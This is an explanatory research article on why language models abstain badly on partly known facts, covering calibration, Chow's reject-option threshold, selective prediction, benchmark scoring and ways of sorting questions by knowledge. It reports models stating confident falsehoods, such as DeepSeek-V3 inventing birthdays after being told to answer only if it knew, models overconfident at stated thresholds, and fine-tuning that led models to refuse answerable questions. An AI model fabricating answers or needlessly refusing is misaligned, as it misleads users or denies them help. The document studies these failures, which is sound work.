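# Why partial knowledge makes it hardest for a language model to know when to abstain

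## What partial knowledge, abstention and calibration mean

A large language model generates text one word or word-piece at a time by assigning a probability to every possible continuation and picking one. People use these models to answer factual questions. When a model lacks the fact, it can output "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, or a plausible falsehood, which most people call a hallucination.

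Models often misjudge whether to answer or abstain. According to one account, the choice is hardest on a subject the model half knows, because it has to judge each question separately, whereas it can answer every question on a subject it knows thoroughly and decline every question on one it knows nothing about. This account combines several claims that need different tests, and "half knows" can mean two different things.

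### How a model comes to hold a fact

Models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, their initial training on a very large collection of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and after each prediction the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the true next word more probable. The model learns facts gradually as a by-product of this process. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to the pretraining text. The model's knowledge of these facts accumulated through many small updates and decayed unless the facts appeared again.

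*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong, roughly linear relationship between how often a fact occurs in the pretraining text and how likely the model is to recall it. Models do worst on facts that occur only once. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on these errors in a simplified setting. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, a model fresh from pretraining should state false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Most facts appear more than once but less often than capitals.

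In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The models first learned how common each value was overall. Their performance then plateaued, no better than that of an ideal guesser who knows those frequencies but nothing about any individual. They linked particular attributes to particular names only after this plateau. Earlier research gives a rough picture of how models recall such facts. Attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, combine the parts of a name. Feed-forward layers then work much like a lookup table with the name as the key, and a final attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

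In one of their results, partial knowledge came with false confidence. Before the models knew any of the people in their training text, they guessed in line with the overall frequencies, which was sensibly uncertain. As soon as they began to know those people, they also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people who were not in the text, though with less confidence than for people they had seen. These were tiny models trained on artificial text, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in commercial systems.

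A model can also encode a fact but fail to recall it when asked, so failing to answer doesn't always mean the fact is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it from the article text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering.

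### What later training adds

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example questions with the responses they want and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research suggesting that fine-tuning may mostly teach a model to express facts it already holds, and that adding new facts this way is slow and can induce hallucinations.

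Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both change how readily a model abstains. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues) describes work that replaced a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on the result. Abstention improved, but other researchers found that such training also made models refuse questions they could have answered. Reinforcement learning can favour abstention if the score ranks it above a wrong answer, but it can also favour guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular tests give zero for both abstentions and errors, so a guess can only raise the score.

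### The vocabulary of answering and abstaining

A closed-book question is a factual question that the model must answer from its parameters, without a document or search tool. Such questions are therefore the natural way to study what a model knows.

Abstention means declining to give an answer. Wen and colleagues treat it as a spectrum that includes partial forms such as "I can't say, but I suppose it might be…", and they also count refusals for safety reasons. The question of partial knowledge concerns only cases where a model abstains because it lacks knowledge.

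A fabrication is a specific false answer that the model states without sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge is still an error, but it is not a fabrication. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, similarly propose to define hallucination as confident error. Counting fabrications takes some care because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, an automatic grader may reject a valid answer when its list of accepted wordings is incomplete.

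A model's confidence is an estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. Researchers can take it from the probability the model assigns to the answer, ask the model to state a percentage, or sample several answers and count how many agree. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

### Two meanings of partial knowledge

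A model can partly know the answer to a single question, getting it right on some tries and wrong on others. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so their answers to the same question can vary. Calderon and colleagues put each question to each model eight times and scored the model on that question by the share of its answers that were correct, excluding the few they could not grade. One question was which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that correctly answers Oasis on five tries and names other bands on three would score 5/8, or about 63%.

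A model can also have partial knowledge of a topic, meaning it has learned some facts about it but not others. For example, in one of the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues invented, James Frida Zhu comes from Shanghai, has a statistics degree from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, lives in Cairo and works for Global Dynamics. A model might have learned the birthplace and the degree but not the employer.

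Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how well they can abstain. Suppose one model always gets three of Zhu's six attributes right and never gets the other three, while another gets each of the six right half the time. Both average 50% on Zhu. The first model could in principle abstain perfectly by answering three questions and declining three. The second can't, because it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on every question. But the first model may still be overconfident if its confidence depends on how familiar Zhu's name is instead of whether it knows the fact. The name is equally familiar in all six questions, so the model would be as confident about the employer, which it doesn't know, as about the birthplace, which it does.

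### The Māori example

The claim about partial knowledge is widely known largely because of *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that OpenAI published with the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Responding to the misconception that only larger models have the intelligence to avoid hallucinating, the post says that a small model may find it easier to know its limits. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas one that knows a little must first work out how likely its answer is to be right.

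The example is an illustration, and the post reports no experiment behind it. The post says only that the model that knows no Māori *can* decline. DeepSeek-V3 could have declined the birthday question too, and was instructed to do so, but it answered. The example also compares two models, which would differ in much more than their knowledge of Māori, while the practical problem is usually one model answering many questions.

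OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori is perfectly calibrated on Māori questions with four options if it guesses at random and reports 25% confidence every time.

The closest measurement is in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), which gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. It measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure is called the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. So in languages the models knew poorly, their confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right, which is consistent with half of OpenAI's account.

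Grimbly did not test the other half of the claim, that abstaining is easy for a model that knows nothing. The study left out three models because they scored no better than chance even in English, and those are the ones most like the model with no Māori. The gap also nearly vanished when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages. Weak confidence may therefore come with hard questions in any language.

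### Three versions of the claim

"Partial knowledge makes it hardest to know when to abstain" can mean any of the following:

- (a) Confidence is least accurate in the middle. On partly known questions or topics, the confidence figure strays furthest from the true chance of being correct.
- (b) The choice to answer or abstain is most often wrong in the middle. The model answers and is mistaken, or abstains where it would have been right.
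- (c) Fabrication is most frequent in the middle.

None of these guarantees the others. Take a model that reports 70% confidence on questions it gets right 90% of the time. Its confidence is poor, but a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong loses nothing by that, because 70% and 90% lead to the same choice. (How sure a model should be before it answers depends on what an error costs.)

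Part of version (b) is true by arithmetic. If a model gets a question right on half its tries, answering will be a mistake half the time and so will abstaining, and no estimate of the model's chances on that question can change this. The more interesting test is whether models, when their success rate is intermediate, choose worse than they could have given what they know.

Version (c) depends heavily on how often a model answers unknown questions. Suppose that a model never hedges, answers 90 of every 100 partly known questions and gets half of those answers wrong, producing 45 fabrications. Almost every answer it gives to an unknown question will be false, so partly known questions are the worst case if it answers 20 of every 100 unknown ones (about 20 fabrications), but not if it answers 60 (about 60). *HalluHard* (2026), a test that compares obscure artworks and research papers with invented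 ones, offers a reason to expect the middle to be worst. It describes obscure subjects as a "dangerous middle zone" because a guess about them has some chance of being right.

### Why a calibrated model can still abstain badly

To decide well when to abstain, a model needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and AUROC measures it. Yona and colleagues give a simple example in which a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect because its confidence matches its average success rate, but the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With a 50% threshold for answering, the model answers everything, including the 40 questions it gets wrong, and with a 70% threshold it abstains on everything, including the 60 it gets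 right.

Real models fall between this case and perfection. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports confidence scores that, after a calibration step, differed from the true accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 on average, but had an AUROC of just 0.63 to 0.75. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, about the best they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was still around 28%. The exact percentages depend on the shape of the simulated data, but that shape is unlikely to account for the whole loss.

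Better calibration does not help here. Recalibrating usually changes the confidence figures (every 90% becomes 70%, say) but keeps their order, so the same answers still rank highest. Grimbly calculated that models held to their English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on the main test, and recalibration of this kind did not change that share.

A model may also have a usable signal and make little use of it. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The report on *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, measures how often a model abstains on the questions it fails to answer correctly. By that measure, o4-mini scores about 1% and GPT-5-thinking-mini about 67%, although they got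 almost the same number of questions right.

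## Deciding when an answer is worth giving

Whether o4-mini or GPT-5-thinking-mini did better on SimpleQA depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got two more right and 49 more wrong. Someone who plans to check every answer might accept that trade, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them should not. Setting a penalty for wrong answers settles which model did better, because the penalty determines how likely an answer must be to be correct before it is worth giving.

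### The threshold for answering

C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 as the best policy for machines that read printed characters, which sometimes do better to pass a smudged letter to a person than to guess. In 1970, Chow worked out how such a machine's refusals trade off against its errors. Engineers call the choice not to classify an input the "reject option."

For a factual question, suppose a correct answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

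p − λ(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining only if this is positive, which happens when p is greater than

t = λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold t is 0.5 if the penalty for an error is 1 point, 0.75 if it is 3 and 0.9 if it is 9. Substituting λ = t/(1 − t) gives an expected gain from answering of (p − t)/(1 − t).

Other scoring scales lead to the same rule. Kalai and colleagues prefer to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for abstaining, because if a blank gets 75% of the credit, people can more easily see that they should guess only when they are more than 75% sure. Chow's version assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a smaller loss c to abstaining, so the threshold is 1 − c.

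*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a choice between two labels. With c = 0.2, the machine should choose "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, choose "no" if it is below 0.2, and reject anything in between. It should abstain only in the middle because a 5% chance of "yes" is a 95% chance of "no". On an open question, a model whose best guess at a band's name has a 5% chance of being right has no good alternative to offer, so it should abstain at low probabilities as well as middling ones.

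Chow's rule only requires the model to put each question on the correct side of the threshold t. The 2020 paper points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, and that in practice they never are.

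### An example with three topics

Suppose an error costs 3 points, so that t = 0.75, and a model faces 100 questions on each of three topics. It knows topic A well and has a 98% chance on every question. It knows almost nothing about topic C and has a 2% chance on every question. On topic B it has a 95% chance on 50 questions and a 5% chance on the other 50. These are the expected scores:

| Topic | Answer everything | Abstain on everything | Choose question by question |
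|---|---|---|---|
| A (known) | +92 | 0 | +92 |
| B (partly known) | −100 | 0 | +40 |
| C (unknown) | −292 | 0 | 0 |

For topics A and C, the model only needs to identify the topic. It can answer every question on A and abstain on every question on C, and judging questions individually would not improve either score. On topic B, a single policy for the whole topic scores 0 at best. The model can earn the other 40 points only if it can tell which answers it knows.

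OpenAI's Māori example is right in this sense, which follows from arithmetic. The arithmetic doesn't show that real models lack the information they need on topic B, or that they use the simple policy on topic C. A model that answers everything on C loses far more than one that answers everything on B.

The information also has to be fairly accurate. Suppose a model sorts topic B's questions into "know" and "don't know" and is equally accurate on both halves. It gains 0.8 points on average for each known question it answers and loses 2.8 for each unknown one, so it has to sort more than 78% of the questions correctly to beat abstaining on everything. At 90% it scores 22 points, a little over half of what perfect sorting would earn. Below 78%, the sensible policy is to decline the whole topic, including the 50 questions it would nearly always get right.

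If the model instead had a 50% chance on every question in topic B, answering them all would again score −100, but it should simply abstain on every one. Partial knowledge makes the decision hard when the model knows some facts in a topic and not others.

### Why the hardest choices are not the costliest

Answering and abstaining are equally good when the chance of being right is t, which depends on the penalty for an error, rather than a fixed 0.5. The benefit of telling topic B's questions apart also depends on that penalty. Compared with the better of the two blanket policies, choosing question by question gains 45 points if the penalty is 1 point, 40 if it is 3 and 25 if it is 9. It gains nothing if the penalty is above 19, because even a 95% chance of being right is then too low to justify answering. It also gains nothing if there is no penalty, because the model should then answer everything.

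Choosing whether to answer is hardest when the chance of success is close to t, but mistakes there lose few points on average. At t = 0.75, answering a question with a 70% chance of success loses an average of 0.2 points compared with abstaining, and abstaining on one with an 80% chance loses the same amount compared with answering. Answering with a 5% chance loses an average of 2.8 points. Needless abstention can never lose more than the 1 point that a correct answer would have earned, while a needless answer can lose up to 3.

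Most of the harm therefore comes from large overconfidence rather than small errors near the threshold. A model does little harm when it is 80% confident but should be 70% confident. It does fourteen times as much when it is 90% confident about James Frida Zhu's employer because it recognises the name, but has only a 5% chance of being right.

### Coverage and selective risk

Often nobody can say how much harm an error would do, but a developer can still describe a model by what share of questions it answers and how often those answers are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this approach selective classification and studied the trade-off between the two measures. For language models, researchers usually call it selective prediction.

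*Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The first, f, produces an answer for each input. The second, g, is 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should output "I don't know". Coverage is the average value of g, which is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those questions, or the share of answers that are wrong if every error counts the same. In the three-topic example, choosing question by question means answering all of A and half of B. Coverage is 150 out of 300, or 50%, and selective risk is 3%.

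Lowering the risk means giving up coverage, with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's 1970 result that the rate at which errors fall as more answers are withheld equals the rejection threshold. At t = 0.75, the least certain answers a model still gives are wrong a quarter of the time, so withholding four of them prevents one error and loses three correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the gain and loss are equal, so the model should stop withholding answers at that threshold.

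A developer can also cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, rather than set a penalty for errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model and contrasts it with Chow's penalty-based model. It is convenient but can lead to odd choices. Suppose the cap in the three-topic example is 5%. The 150 good answers have a selective risk of only 3%, so a model that maximises coverage should also answer three questions from the unknown half of topic B, even though it has only a 5% chance of answering each correctly. This raises the selective risk to 4.8%, which is still below the cap.

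### Why pretrained models guess

None of this explains why models answer questions they should decline. Kalai and colleagues offered a two-part explanation in their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The first part concerns pretraining and gives the reasoning behind their lower bound on false birthdays.

The argument begins with an estimate by Alan Turing. If new questions come from the same source as the training text, the chance that the next one is about a person whose birthday never appeared is roughly the share of training examples that appeared exactly once. If many people appear only once, there must be many more who haven't appeared yet. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, so any date it gives has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It could abstain, but it gives a date anyway because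 pretraining teaches it to imitate the text, and text that mentions a birthday normally gives the date.

In the *Nature* version, the theorem has this form:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the share of training examples that appear once, E is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. With a billion examples, s = 20% and δ = 0, it gives an error rate of at least 19%. With a million examples, that minimum falls to 8%.

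The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from the text it imitates. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements it rates as likely with how often those statements occur in that text. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, but this differs from having accurate confidence in one's answers. A model that abstains on every unfamiliar birthday departs from the text, and so has a large δ, even if its confidence is perfectly accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't make false answers inevitable. The 2025 preprint gives the example of a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

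The birthday bound follows from a more general result about recognising false statements. Suppose the model's own probabilities are used to classify statements in a test set, half of them true and half random false ones. The model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus δ and a term that is small when there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones. If nothing in the training data separates true from false, the classifier is wrong half the time, and nearly everything the model generates is false.

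The theorem uses the number of facts seen only once to estimate how many facts the model has not seen at all. It does not claim that models get facts wrong *because* they have seen them only once. An ideal learner could memorise every birthday after one exposure and still make this many errors, because the errors would be on birthdays it had never seen. Real models need several exposures to learn a fact, so they will also make errors on facts they have seen once or a few times.

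Kalai and colleagues discuss an exception that bears more directly on partial knowledge. Books and articles tend to be cited in many places, so few of them should appear only once, and the theorem predicts few errors. Yet fabricated references have been a well-known problem. They attribute this to neural networks storing information less reliably than databases. If so, these errors concern things that appeared repeatedly in training but that the model learned imperfectly.

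Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models, small enough to control, on 10,000 film facts such as who starred in a film and who directed it. These models choose each item based only on the previous one. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the error rate to stay well below 100% without breaking the bound.

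They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, repeating some of the examples to distort the training data. In one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of them ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models worse, but early repetition helped them by 8–10%. The results broadly support the theorem's account of when models generate falsehoods. They provide little evidence about abstention, because these models had no examples of it to learn from.

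### What happens when errors cost nothing

The second part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation, that most tests reward guessing, follows from the threshold rule. If errors carry no penalty, λ = 0 and t = 0, so even guessing a birthday at random has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, graders rate responses out of 10, and under its instructions they might give an abstention 3 or 4 and a passable answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

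Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again without telling the models how it would be scored. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each error loses more than about 0.08 points.

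When asked to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose by about 6 points to 21.8%. Since it answered about another 62% of the questions, its chance of being right on those it had been declining was probably around 9%. With any ordinary penalty for errors, it was right to decline most of them.

They propose writing the penalty into the question, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. (The preprint lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, and the later version uses 3.) They tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they all scored below zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question.

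A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were correct. The models were told to answer only when they were more than 75% sure, so on average they were overconfident about the questions they answered. This is some of the most direct evidence that models apply the threshold badly even when they know it. The experiment didn't separate partly known facts from unknown ones, so it doesn't show which kind the mistakes were about.

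In one check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Without a stated penalty, it lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

The incentive argument shows what a developer who optimises for accuracy would choose. The experiment involved no training, so it did not address how much of the hallucination in current models comes from such choices. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real life. A better scoring rule also can't give a model information it lacks.

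### Guarantees that hold only on average

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for when to withhold a model's answers, without changing the model itself. The method, conformal abstention, adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to make guarantees about new ones.

The developer starts with a set of n questions whose answers are known. The model answers each one, and each answer gets an uncertainty score, which could, for example, be low when the model gave high probability to the words of its answer. The developer decides what share of questions the model should answer, say half, and sets the cut-off so that half of the scores fall below it. The system then answers a new question only if its score is below the cut-off. If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score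 is equally likely to fall at any position among the old scores, so the chance that the system answers it is between 50% and 50% plus 1/(n + 1).

A second guarantee concerns how often the answers are correct. Suppose that n is 1,000, that the model gets 60% of all the questions right, and that the cut-off keeps at least 70% of those right answers. The system then answers at least 42% of all questions correctly. It answers about 50% of questions in total, so at least 84% of its answers should be right. This calculation treats the model's accuracy on the 1,000 questions as its true accuracy, but the measured figure is only an estimate, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

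In earlier work, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues limited the chance that a model both answers a question and gets it wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that users care more about the chance that an answer they receive is wrong. The two can differ greatly. If a system answers only 10% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, half of its answers are wrong.

The full method, which also uses signals from inside the model, gave answers that were correct 75.0% of the time on average across six datasets. This was better than the methods it was compared with. But if a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answers with that accuracy total 0 points on average, the same as abstaining every time.

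Both guarantees are averages over the whole mix of questions, so they can hold even when the model does badly on one group. Suppose a system gives 100 answers. Eighty are about things it knows well, and 2% of those are wrong. The other 20 are about things it partly knows, and 40% of those are wrong. The two groups contribute 1.6 and 8 errors, for an overall error rate of 9.6%, so the system meets a guarantee that 90% of its answers will be correct. Yet the 20 answers about things it partly knows account for five-sixths of the errors. Their 60% accuracy is below a threshold of 0.75, so at that threshold the system should have abstained on those questions. Answering them reduces its expected score from 73.6 to 61.6.

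The average is even less useful to a user who asks mostly the second kind of question. If half of a user's answers concern partly known things, 21% of them will be wrong, and the guarantee no longer applies because the mix has changed. A developer could set a separate cut-off for each group, but would first need a way to tell which answers the model knows, partly knows or doesn't know.

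## Sorting questions by what the model knows and scoring each group

No one can tell which facts a model knows by looking at its parameters, so researchers have to infer it. They can ask the same question many times and count the right answers, use the subject's fame as a rough proxy for knowledge, or control what the model sees in training. These methods can put the same question in different groups, and the counts of right answers vary most from one repeat to the next when the model only partly knows the answer.

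### Counting right answers

The most widely used sorting method comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They worked with PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they began each prompt with four example questions and answers of the same kind. For every question they drew ten random sets of examples. With each set, the model gave one greedy answer, made by always taking the most probable next word, and 16 sampled answers, which involve some randomness. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, which they sorted as follows:

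| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of their questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct, but not all | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind (HighlyKnown). When asked for the capital of Toledo District, it sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan (MaybeKnown). The MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions are roughly the partly known ones, and together they made up 40% of the total.

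There is no independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked these labels by testing fine-tuned versions of the model on questions left out of their training. These versions got at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions right, and at least 95% of the HighlyKnown ones if training stopped early. The Unknown and HighlyKnown labels therefore seem sound. An alternative method, which labelled a question Unknown if the model gave a low probability that the true answer was correct, put many more questions that the fine-tuned models could answer in the Unknown group. Using fewer than ten sets of examples did the same.

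Other researchers use fewer answers and fixed cut-offs. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English, normally with eight sampled answers each. It classed a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. A fact that a model gets right once in eight tries is therefore unknown by this rule but at least weakly known by the 2024 rule, so the two studies' results about "partly known" facts do not describe quite the same thing.

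### Using fame, invention or controlled training instead

Counting answers takes a lot of work, and an easier approach is to assume that models know more about famous subjects. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured popularity by traffic, such as page views and votes, or by the number of recorded facts or works when there was no traffic data. Citation counts can play the same role for research papers. The study ranked the subjects and divided them into head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. The head of the film list contained only 767 titles, about 0.01% of all the films.

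Popularity predicts a model's average accuracy, but not whether it knows a particular fact. Even for popular (head) subjects, GPT-4 answered only 40% of questions correctly, compared with 19% for obscure (tail) ones. Aijaz and colleagues found that popularity alone separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of at most 0.60. Popularity is also measured per subject, so it is the same for all six questions about James Frida Zhu.

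Asking about invented subjects makes it more certain that the model lacks the answer. It can't know the founder of an institute that doesn't exist, so any specific founder it names is false. But such questions can't be used to measure needless abstention, because abstaining is always right, or to test partial knowledge. Questions about obscure real subjects don't isolate partial knowledge either, because they cover a mixture of known, partly known and unknown facts, in proportions that differ from model to model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) uses a set of 3,000 questions, 750 of which concern real facts chosen for their obscurity. Fourteen models gave correct, unhedged answers to 23.6% of those 750 on average.

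The most controlled method is to choose which facts the model sees in training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented biographies and continued a model's pretraining on some of them while withholding others. The model certainly doesn't know the withheld facts, but it may not have learned all the facts it saw, so researchers still have to test it on those. Results on invented people may also not carry over to real facts, which is why Gekhman and colleagues decided against using fake facts.

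### How sorting goes wrong

**Lucky guesses.** One of the WeaklyKnown questions asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The model's answers included film director, actor, musician and, correctly, journalist. A model that knew nothing about McGrew could produce the same list by guessing common occupations. If each guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, the chance that 160 guesses all miss is about 0.03%. Even for a birthday, 160 random guesses would include the true date about 36% of the time. Taking more samples makes the problem worse if one correct answer is enough for a question to count as known. If the cut-off is higher, such as 25% correct, more samples help, except on questions with very few plausible answers.

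**Dependence on the prompt.** Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested questions in 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version led to the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation. The labels mostly settled after about ten wordings. But further wordings can only turn confabulations into illusions, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how many facts the model cannot reach.

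An illusion may also be only weak evidence that the model knows the answer. For the typical question in this category, one model answered only 17% of the wordings correctly and another 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not give the answer away, but this does not rule out lucky guesses.

Sampling can label a fact unknown when the model has stored it but fails to recall it, which happened often in tests by Calderon and colleagues. The label may change if the model reasons first. In tests by Aijaz and colleagues, turning on reasoning raised the share of Arabic questions labeled known for Gemma-4-12B from 6.5% to 9.0%. Labels used to decide when a model should abstain should therefore come from tests that match how the model will be used. A model that can't recall a fact without reasoning should decline the question when it can't reason, even if the fact is stored in its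 parameters.

Graders that reject valid wordings make known facts look partly known or unknown. In a pilot for the Arabic study, accepting alternative names raised the number of facts classed as known in English from 6 to 30 out of 200.

**Sampling error.** Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 5 tries out of 16. Its estimated success rate is 31%, with a standard error of

√(0.3125 × 0.6875 / 16) ≈ 0.116,

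or nearly 12 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 14% to 56%. Getting the standard error down to 3 points would take about 240 tries.

These errors matter most near a cut-off. If a model's true success rate on a question is 25%, it will get at most one of eight answers right about 37% of the time, and the rule used by Aijaz and colleagues will then label the fact unknown. When they drew fresh answers from the same model to the same questions for 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak labels, used for partly known facts, did.

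The same problem appears in mathematics. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, sorted problems by whether a small model solved them at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two such sortings as the number of problems that both placed in the low-scoring group, divided by the number that either placed there. They predicted agreement of 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16, and projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242. An earlier rule had excluded 218 problems because at least one training run never solved them. In 128 later attempts, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

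These attempts are best pooled. With 128 attempts per problem, estimating one success rate from all of them gave agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four batches and requiring every batch to label the problem as hard gave 0.79. The number of attempts needed would differ for factual questions, since it depends on how many questions lie near the cut-off.

### Why scoring needs fresh answers

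Sampling error causes a further problem if researchers use the same answers to sort the questions and to score the model. Imagine 1,000 questions, on each of which a model has exactly a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence. Its confidence is perfect. Now draw eight answers to each question and sort them by the 75% and 25% cut-offs:

| Label | Expected number of questions | Accuracy on the same answers | Accuracy on fresh answers |
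|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 145 | 78% | 50% |
| Partly known | 820 | 47% | 50% |
| Unknown | 35 | 11% | 50% |

The model looks underconfident by 28 points on "known" questions and overconfident by 39 points on "unknown" ones when it is scored on the same answers used to sort them. Both gaps are entirely artifacts of the sorting, which picked out questions on which the model happened to do well or badly. Scoring fresh answers removes this false miscalibration because their luck is independent of the luck that determined the groups. It doesn't correct the labels, though, and 180 of the 1,000 questions, all of which are partly known, are still in the wrong group.

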